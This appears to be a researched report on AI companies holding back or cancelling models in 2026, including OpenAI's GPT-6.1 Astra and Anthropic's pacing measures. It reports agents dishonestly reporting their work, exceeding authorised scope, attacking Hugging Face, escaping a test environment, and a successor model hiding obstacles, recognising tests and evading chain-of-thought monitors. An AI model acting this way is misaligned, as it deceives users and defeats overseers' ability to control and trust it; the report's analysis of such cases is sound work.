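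OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards, much as Anthropic later did with Fable 5. OpenAI's Trusted Access programme offered vetted defenders versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 with fewer restrictions on security work. Both companies kept their least restricted models from the general public, but OpenAI's ordinary customers got a model of this strength at least 40 days before Anthropic's did.

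GPT-5.5 must have been well advanced before 7 April, since the institute had tested it by the end of that month, so Anthropic's waiting was not what let OpenAI catch up. The restriction gave OpenAI its clearest opportunity in government work. In early May, while the White House was urging Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos, OpenAI was helping federal agencies, local governments and American allies to sign up for Trusted Access.

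Any such gain was small compared with Anthropic's growth. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than twice Anthropic's. Anthropic's passed $47 billion in May 2026, and Lipschultz and Metz put OpenAI's at just over $40 billion in August, although the companies count revenue differently. If Anthropic lost customers because they couldn't have Mythos, it gained many more for other reasons.

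OpenAI released its next models, the GPT-5.6 family, to the public in July after previewing them for the government. By then, Fable 5 was back on sale.

No published test appears to show a Chinese model matching Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. This is partly a gap in the evidence, because the AI Security Institute named only Anthropic and OpenAI models in its comparisons. Kimi K2.7's success with the flaws in the Amazon report is little evidence of a match, since much weaker models managed some of the same tasks. On 2 June, Anthropic still expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months, and thought they might release them without safeguards.

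### What defenders did with the time

In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. The security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many fixes as usual in its latest release.

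These partners employed people who could repair their own code. Progress was far slower in the open-source software that other programs rely on, much of which is maintained by volunteers. Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 such projects, and the table shows the progress made by 22 May.

| Open-source vulnerabilities, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
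| Of these, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers, including some unchecked ones | 530 |
| Reported flaws known to be fixed | 75 |

Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Many maintainers had been receiving large numbers of worthless AI-written bug reports, so Anthropic and outside security firms reproduced most flaws before reporting them, which also took time.

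In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked Anthropic's public list of findings almost five months after the project began. By then the company had counted 26,153 possible flaws of all severities. The list showed 202 as fixed, while Anthropic claimed 421 on its dashboard. Another 245 had been withdrawn, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim that more than 90 percent of its checked findings were real.

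The model had also overrated the flaws' severity. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5 percent of the flaws high or critical, while the maintainers had rated only 51.3 percent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but these figures come from Anthropic's data. The figures appear to leave out most of what partners fixed in their own products, so they understate what the project achieved.

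Nine weeks was too short for much of this work. By convention, security researchers give developers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, so even the flaws that Anthropic reported on 7 April had not reached that deadline when Fable 5 came out. GPT-5.5 had come out even sooner. Companies that could fix their own software benefited from the head start, but most open-source projects were still waiting for a report or working on a fix. Those projects had to rely on Fable 5's classifiers to keep attackers from finding the same flaws.

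The restriction also left out most defenders. Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations would need the best available tools, but only about 200 had access to Mythos Preview even after the June expansion. The others could use weaker models, which were often good enough. In three weeks, businesses using Anthropic's scanning tool, Claude Security, fixed more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale.

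## OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In internal tests, the model had been less honest about its work than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. OpenAI's concern was the model's own behaviour, whereas Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview because of what people might do with it. OpenAI released a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, to mixed early reviews. Google and Anthropic had both released strong models in the meantime.

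### The summer's incidents

By 2026 AI companies were selling their best models as agents, programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An agent that ignores a limit can do damage outside the conversation with its user. In July, models that OpenAI was testing planned and carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face without human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its launch strategy after the attack and would give only a handful of partners access to the most advanced security abilities of its next model, GPT-6 Astra.

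GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called it a "generational leap" and said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

OpenAI then disclosed further cases of agents exceeding their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. In the week before the cancellation, it paused training of its most advanced models. The company said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press, 2026).

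The pause in training did not cause the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI had already trained the model, but both decisions came from the same worry.

### The two faults

The Wall Street Journal first reported the cancellation. In *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Zeff (2026) wrote that OpenAI had planned to launch the model "in the coming days or weeks" in ChatGPT and its programming agent, Codex. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than the company's earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

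Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It did not always tell users honestly what it had or had not done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI calls the second problem "scope authorization".

In a statement that Beaumont quoted, Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence is much of what customers pay for in an agent, because long jobs require it to keep working when it meets an obstacle. But a persistent agent may get around the obstacle in ways its user never intended, and if it then gives a false account of what it did, the user may not find out. The journalist Jasper Jackson called the two faults a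 potentially dangerous combination in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026).

The model was nearly a finished product. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought OpenAI might have announced the model at DevDay, its annual developer conference, on 29 September. Instead, the cancellation became public the evening before.

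The safety explanation is about as well supported here as it is for Mythos Preview. OpenAI gave its reason at once and named faults specific enough to embarrass it. No report suggests that the company lacked the chips to run the model or found it disappointing in other respects. OpenAI did have some political reasons to look careful that week. Brockman was due at a White House meeting of AI executives on the same day as the conference, and Altman had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. But there were less drastic ways to look careful than dropping a flagship model days before it could go on sale.

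News organisations disagreed about whether OpenAI had cancelled the model or only postponed it. Beaumont described a delay, and Gangwar thought the company might still launch it. OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2, which makes the decision a cancellation.

### How long the delay lasted

GPT-6.2 Astra launched 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra终于上线，从PPT做到发动机*, an article on the Chinese technology site TMTPost. OpenAI's customers went without a new top model for that time, but the figure overstates the delay caused by the cancellation. Even if GPT-6.1 Astra had passed every test, it would not have been available until October, 28 to 58 days after GPT-6 Astra's September launch.

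The delay until GPT-6.1 Astra's replacement lasted 47 days if OpenAI would otherwise have released Astra on 1 October, or 17 days if it would have released it on 31 October. Zeff's "coming days or weeks" suggests a date in the first half of October, so the true figure is probably closer to 47.

Even this range depends on treating the two models as equivalent. OpenAI said in September that it expected its future models to be more capable than GPT-6.1 Astra, so customers who waited probably got a better model in November than they would have had in October. The cancellation may also have brought the replacement forward by freeing staff to work on it.

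The training pause does not seem to have delayed GPT-6.2 Astra much. Dan Shipper, founder of the AI media company Every, said his team had tested it for weeks before the launch, according to TMTPost. OpenAI therefore had a usable version by late October or early November, only about a month after the pause began, and had probably done much of the training before the pause.

### What OpenAI kept releasing

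The restraint applied only to the top model. OpenAI kept updating its cheaper models, Sol, Terra and Luna, throughout the autumn. The dates in the table come mostly from the company's safety documents, including *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (OpenAI, 2026).

| 2026 | OpenAI's releases after the cancellation |
|---|---|
| 29 September | Always-on agents called dots, which run on GPT-6 Astra |
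| By late October | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| 7 October | Updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra |
| 29 October | Another update to GPT-6 Luna |
| 5 November | GPT-6 Cyber, for security work |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

OpenAI tested the cheaper models for similar faults. For example, it tested whether GPT-6.1 Terra respected warnings and avoided deceiving users. A weaker model with the same faults would also usually do less harm, so it was reasonable to hold back Astra and sell the others.

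The dots are harder to reconcile with the company's caution. OpenAI introduced these agents, which it described as "built to handle everything", the day after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra for exceeding its authority. They ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, which had done better on the two tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed. But because the dots never switch off, they have more chances to go wrong than an agent that a user starts for a single task.

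Customers had plenty of new products. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) noted that OpenAI was releasing models more slowly than its rivals. By the end of the month, Gangwar described OpenAI's pace as "breakneck".

### What rivals released

Google and Anthropic were even busier at the top of the market. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the seven weeks to 18 November. Anthropic had made Claude Opus 5.5 available by late October, and it launched the more expensive Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests models and combines the results in its Intelligence Index, published a new ranking after each major launch.

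| 2026 | Model | Rank on release |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Gemini 4 Carbon (Google), for selected users | First |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | First |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | Second |
| 18 November | Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | Third |

Google therefore took first place while OpenAI had no new flagship on the market. GPT-6.1 Astra might have taken first place earlier in October, but it probably would not have kept it, because Fable 5.2 outscored even GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably the stronger of the two OpenAI models. So OpenAI lost at most 39 days, from 1 October to 9 November, as the maker of the best model that anyone could buy. That maximum assumes the earliest possible launch and a score high enough to lead, but nobody outside OpenAI has published a test of GPT-6.1 Astra.

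There is no sign that either rival changed its plans because of the cancellation. Google's run of releases began at about the time of OpenAI's announcement, and large models take months to train and test. Any advantage OpenAI gave up went to other American companies, which together with OpenAI held the top three places in mid-November.

### Revenue, users and business customers

OpenAI has published no figure that isolates the effect of the cancellation, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. Annualised revenue was just over $40 billion in August, or about $110 million a day. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have raised sales by 5 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration, a delay of 17 to 47 days cost OpenAI about $90 million to $260 million in lost sales. The higher amount is less than 1 percent of a year's revenue.

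Consumers do not seem to have left ChatGPT, which was still gaining users quickly that autumn. Most of them would not have noticed the missing model, because OpenAI offered GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra only to subscribers, and about one ChatGPT user in 12 pays.

OpenAI was most likely to lose business customers, because they use agents for demanding work and can switch to a competitor fairly easily. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 gave them good reasons to try one. No public survey of business spending seems to cover October and November, so a modest shift towards Anthropic or Google could have gone unrecorded. Such a shift alone would be weak evidence that the cancellation drove customers away, because Fable 5.2 would have attracted some of them even if OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra.

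Any estimate of the loss should also allow for what a bad release would have cost. An incident at a large customer, weeks after the company admitted that its agents had got into government websites, could have led to costly lawsuits and lost contracts.

### Was the replacement safer?

OpenAI published its own test results when it launched GPT-6.2 Astra. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception", which concerns whether a model reports the obstacles it meets. Failing to report them is similar to one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra.

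*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reviews the document (Mowshowitz, 2026). By OpenAI's account, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people want. The two were particularly close on tests of agent work, which suggests that OpenAI had largely fixed the tendency to exceed instructions. But the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

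OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it reported its work less honestly than GPT-6 Astra. Seven weeks later, the company released another model that was also worse than GPT-6 Astra in a related way. The second regression may have been much smaller, but outsiders cannot check because OpenAI does not appear to have published GPT-6.1 Astra's scores or the level it would have had to reach.

Some other results were also worse than GPT-6 Astra's:

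- GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. A model that behaves better under test than in use will get scores that flatter it.
- In some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers or acts.
- OpenAI found that the model had become easier to trick into giving dangerous help, and changed which high-risk requests it refuses. Mowshowitz judged that this partly solved the problem.

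These weaknesses mattered more because the new model was more capable. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical for hacking, the same as GPT-6 Astra, and it is the first model OpenAI has sold with a High rating for AI self-improvement. Mowshowitz argued that similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because with each generation the tests become less reliable and alignment becomes harder. He had also not considered GPT-6 Astra well aligned.

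Outside testing by the AI Security Institute does not seem to make the replacement look much better. Mowshowitz used the heading "Misaligned!" for his discussion of the findings.

GPT-6.2 Astra was probably safer than the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, at least in staying within its instructions. On the published evidence, it was no safer than GPT-6 Astra, which customers already had. The delay therefore kept a less safe model off the market for a few weeks but did not give customers a safer one than they already had.

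### Early reviews

OpenAI presented GPT-6.2 Astra as a model for professional work such as spreadsheets, slides, programming and engineering design. The company cut the price by 20 percent, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the model set records on several professional and scientific tests at less than a third of its predecessor's cost per task.

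TMTPost collected complaints from some early users. Matt Shumer, an AI entrepreneur who had praised GPT-6 Astra at length, called the new models basically unusable and said they were worse than Opus 5.5 in almost every important way. Shipper's team at Every thought GPT-6.2 Astra wrote less well than its predecessor because its prose was sometimes too terse to follow.

The developer Theo Browne liked the model's code reviews and 3D games but found it maddening on long projects. It worked for seven days to make a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) faster and smaller, but left it 56 percent slower. Another time, it worked on a new video game level for two hours, then stopped and prompted him for the name of an internal video file.

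That last complaint is nearly the opposite of the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, which did too much without asking. OpenAI may have overcorrected by training the replacement to ask permission more often. This is a guess, since the company has not linked the two, but Shumer also suspected that something had gone badly wrong in post-training. Such caution would be a drawback of the safety work that a count of days does not include.

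Other testers had better experiences. ClickUp, an office software company and OpenAI partner, ran a blind comparison of GPT-6.2 Astra and the model it was already using. It found that GPT-6.2 Astra used about 40 percent fewer tokens and needed about 30 percent fewer rounds of correction.

Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI replied to the critics that the company had made substantial changes in the three to four days before launch, which he believed some reviewers had missed. This may be a fair defence of the product, but if reviewers were judging an out-of-date version, some outside safety testers may have been too, as the Alignment Research Center was with GPT-4.

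### Restraint or quality control?

On one view, OpenAI deserves no special credit for withdrawing GPT-6.1 Astra, just as a carmaker deserves none for postponing a launch after finding faulty brakes. Businesses do not want an agent that misreports its work or uses services they have not approved, and OpenAI would have suffered if it had sold them one. It also had a better model on the way.

GPT-6.1 Astra's faults were product defects as well as dangers, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to cancel it in addition to its stated safety concern. The commercial reason to hold back Voice Engine was much weaker, because it worked well and people wanted to buy it. The GPT-6.1 Astra case is therefore weaker evidence than Voice Engine that OpenAI will put safety first when doing so is expensive.

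Quality control only partly explains the cancellation, which Zeff described as a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release for safety reasons. AI companies routinely sell models that are worse than the previous version in some respects, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable overall, so OpenAI could have sold it with a warning or limited what it was allowed to do. When an agent breaks into somebody else's website, much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product, and a company concerned only with customer satisfaction would give that harm too little weight.

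Jackson gave OpenAI credit for what he accepted was probably the right decision, but objected that a private company should not be making it. The events of November strengthen his objection. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran most of the tests, and decided that one model with a reporting problem had failed and another had passed. Both decisions may have been right, but the public can compare the second model only with OpenAI's description of the first.

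## Anthropic delays new models in November 2026 and asks rivals to slow down

Two months after OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, Anthropic disclosed several delays of its own. On 30 November 2026, 11 days after the company's shares began trading, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In it, he also asked Congress to slow down every company that builds frontier models. Some news reports mistakenly said that Anthropic had put off a release by six weeks. The six weeks refer to the training of a model that does not exist yet.

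### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei described three delays and one new rule.

| What Anthropic held back | Until when |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring |
| Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
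| Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research on improving later models | 14 days after training |

The six-week delay applies to pre-training, as the passage from Amodei quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) makes clear. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on the first two delays but wrongly gives six weeks as the length of the release pause. The headline of Fortune's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) makes a similar mistake, although the article correctly says that the company had pushed back training.

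Only the pause in general release, among the four measures, is release restraint in the ordinary sense, because Anthropic could have sold those models. Amodei did not name them or say how long Anthropic had held them back or whether the pause was over. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier, so the pause may have delayed that model, a later one or both.

The other measures cover internal use of a new model by staff and their AI agents, before any customer has access. OpenAI's models were at that stage when they attacked Hugging Face. The 14-day rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build the next ones. Amodei called the rule an experiment and a "first small step".

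### Safety, timing and the share price

Amodei said the training delay would give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. He said no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mostly from the teams that handle pre-training, reinforcement learning and running the models. According to Nolan, it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Anthropic probably would not reassign so many of the people who build its products if it only wanted to look careful.

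It is harder to tell whether the six weeks were a real sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pre-training a generation of models and would have spent the time on post-training anyway. Another pointed out that the delay would end around when the new Congress took its seats. Nobody outside Anthropic has published its training schedule, so neither suspicion can be ruled out. A third commenter replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose a fake pause that had been announced so publicly.

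Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), a gain of roughly $250 billion at the company's November valuation. The delay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic's models had found a way to attack encryption, and on the Monday the company disclosed such a discovery. Still, if investors reward a company for announcing a delay, the announcement is a less costly signal than Amodei's description of the six weeks as "very substantial" suggests.

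### Why waiting alone can cost more than waiting together

Amodei wants rivals to be bound by the same rules because a company that waits alone may lose customers to one that does not. Game theorists call the simplest version of this problem the prisoner's dilemma. In the table, two labs each choose whether to wait for more safety work or release at once. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the lab.

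| | Lab B waits | Lab B releases |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A waits | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| Lab A releases | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by releasing and 3 by waiting. If B releases, A gets 1 by releasing and nothing by waiting. So A does better by releasing no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. Both release and get 1 each, when they would have had 3 each if both had waited. A report that Fudan University summarises applies this reasoning to AI. A lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer, so the report proposes a pause that takes effect only if leading labs in several countries stop together and can check on each other.

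The result depends on the payoffs. Suppose a lab that releases while the other waits gets 2 instead of 4, perhaps because a serious accident would hurt it too. Then each lab prefers to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. The labs need a reliable way to check on each other, but no longer need a law that forces them to wait. And if a lab loses very little by waiting alone, it can wait whatever the other does. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when it held back Mythos Preview, a much better outcome than the zero the table gives a lab that waits alone.

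Repetition also changes the result. Suppose the labs face the same choice with every new model, and each delays release as long as the other does. Once either breaks the arrangement, both release every later model immediately. A lab that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, compared with 3 in every round if it keeps waiting. If a lab values each round at a fraction *d* of the one before, waiting is worthwhile when 3/(1 − *d*) is at least 4 + *d*/(1 − *d*), or when *d* is at least one third. Most companies value next year's model at more than a third of this year's. But the arrangement fails if the labs can't see what each other is doing, or if one of them expects the next model to decide the race and leave no later rounds.

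Mutual restraint can also fail because of a third developer that hasn't agreed to it. If two American labs wait for each other, both may fall behind a Chinese lab.

### A model of a race to a single winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds the risk of disaster to the calculation. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team hates losing to that rival.

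When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's caution depends on its lead, *L*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − *L*, so winning is worth about *s* − *L* to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower will therefore choose the lower safety level to win whenever *s* is greater than *L*/*e*, so *L*/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without prompting the follower to do this.

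If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.4. At an enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be completely safe.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the race generally becomes more dangerous with more teams and more enmity between them, particularly when taking risks matters more than skill. To their surprise, the danger also grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. This is a problem for proposals that labs be more open with one another. Outside inspectors would avoid it if they reported whether a lab was keeping its safety promises without revealing how far ahead it was.

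Amodei made a similar argument in September, writing that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. But the model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, that safety work always slows a team down, and that each team chooses its safety level once. The chatbot market has not worked like that so far, since Google and Anthropic both recovered from a late start. The model fits better if AI can soon improve itself without people, because an early lead could then grow very quickly.

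Amodei also argues that safety can benefit a company competitively. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful company attracts staff and customers, and others copy its practices to keep their own. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice persuaded them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in it. His evidence is his own hiring experience, and it concerns practices, which are easier to copy than a delay.

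### From separate promises to joint ones

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training, alone if necessary, whenever its models' abilities outran its safeguards. It dropped that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy to separate what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Anthropic also argued that if careful developers paused and others did not, the least careful would set the pace. It kept a narrower promise to delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

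This was a large change for Anthropic, which had cited the danger of a race when it held back the first Claude in 2022. Critics could reasonably object that a promise to stop is most useful when competitors continue.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists objections raised within two days, including that the request was naive about China and that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself.

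The companies slowed some of that work over the next few weeks, starting with OpenAI. It paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). By early September, Anthropic had also announced temporary changes to its pace. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that these moves were a good first step but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of one-off decisions.

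*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a group of badly aligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, later provided some outside support for the first reason. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data, it estimated in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier.

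His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. They would need the government's help, since competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, including China.

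*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the other leading labs backed the plan within hours. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right", although he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed an hour and a half later, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that evening that the direction was correct. OpenAI's chief scientist had called for an industry slowdown a few days before, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026), so Amodei did not have to persuade a reluctant OpenAI.

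In November Amodei took some small steps back toward acting alone. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model can help build its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

### How rivals and Washington responded

No rival is known to have delayed a model in response to Anthropic's November announcement. OpenAI had shown the most restraint by then, but its training pauses and its cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra came earlier and followed problems with its own models. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's September pause began after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet.

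OpenAI has supported the idea of joint limits. In September Altman said it would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He accepted that the shift towards safety would have downsides. He later took his staff through three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, and The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that he would struggle to get every frontier developer to agree on one. On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people and a requirement that labs prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold.

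Google's response was more general. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Musk and Meta do not seem to have responded publicly to the November essay. Meta and Musk's company had both signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September, along with Google, OpenAI and others.

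The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It fits the administration's general approach, which Basu summed up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. It has also taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. But VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Amodei's first essay.

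### Fourteen days

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's offer is trivial. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he compares the company to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. If it takes six more generations of Claude to reach an AI that nobody can stop, six waits of 14 days would delay it by 84 days. He considers that estimate generous because it assumes no progress happens during the waits. He believes a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop, whatever its competitors do.

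The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has modelled the effect of each measure. The table gives its median estimates from *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026).

| Measure | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every model improvement from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
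| Wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The six-week delay in pre-training, which got the headlines, delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in the same model, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Researchers can keep improving their methods while the training run waits, so the run starts later but with better methods. By contrast, a 14-day wait keeps researchers from using the best AI model in their work, and it does so again with each generation.

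These forecasts concern machines that nobody has built, and Lifland stresses that they are very uncertain, but they are still more useful than comparing six weeks with two. On these figures, Häggström is right that 14 days gains little time, but the rule matters more than the delay that Amodei called very substantial. Lifland also sees some value in practising a method that a law might later extend.

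Anthropic has not promised to keep the rule permanently, and the wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. A developer could weaken the rule by doing more of its research with the previous model, or by improving a model in steps that are each too small to trigger the wait.

### Slowing down only at home

Lifland's larger objection is that a domestic slowdown can't provide enough time. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If China refused, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

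Amodei believes stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he came to believe otherwise. He thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the danger. He also argues that the United States can be more cautious if it slows China through export controls on chips, and he supports three bills for that purpose (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

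Amodei and Lifland disagree largely about how long the safety research will take. If Amodei is right, a lead of several months plus tighter export controls might provide much of the time needed, but if Lifland is right, even the 90-day wait is far too short. Neither can prove their estimate. That is a reason to start talking to China early, because governments need years to negotiate such an agreement and can abandon it if it proves unnecessary.

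Mowshowitz questions whether Anthropic needs to lead the industry. Amodei admits that leading the industry also speeds it up, and that his "race to the top" would still work to some extent if Anthropic were second. A company that took this seriously could let a competitor release the stronger model first, which is roughly what some people once thought Anthropic had promised to do.

### Whom the rules would serve

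David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators, but that the same rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses are adopting.

Fixed costs favour large companies, and Anthropic would benefit if fewer start-ups could challenge it. But Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier developers, and few companies that adapt a small model for their own use would count as frontier developers. The wording of the law Congress passed would determine whether it covered custom versions of powerful open-weight models.

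Two of Amodei's other positions also count against the idea that he is protecting Anthropic. He wants states to be able to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes any weakening of AI companies' liability for harm. A company seeking favorable regulation would normally want a single set of federal rules and some protection from lawsuits in return.

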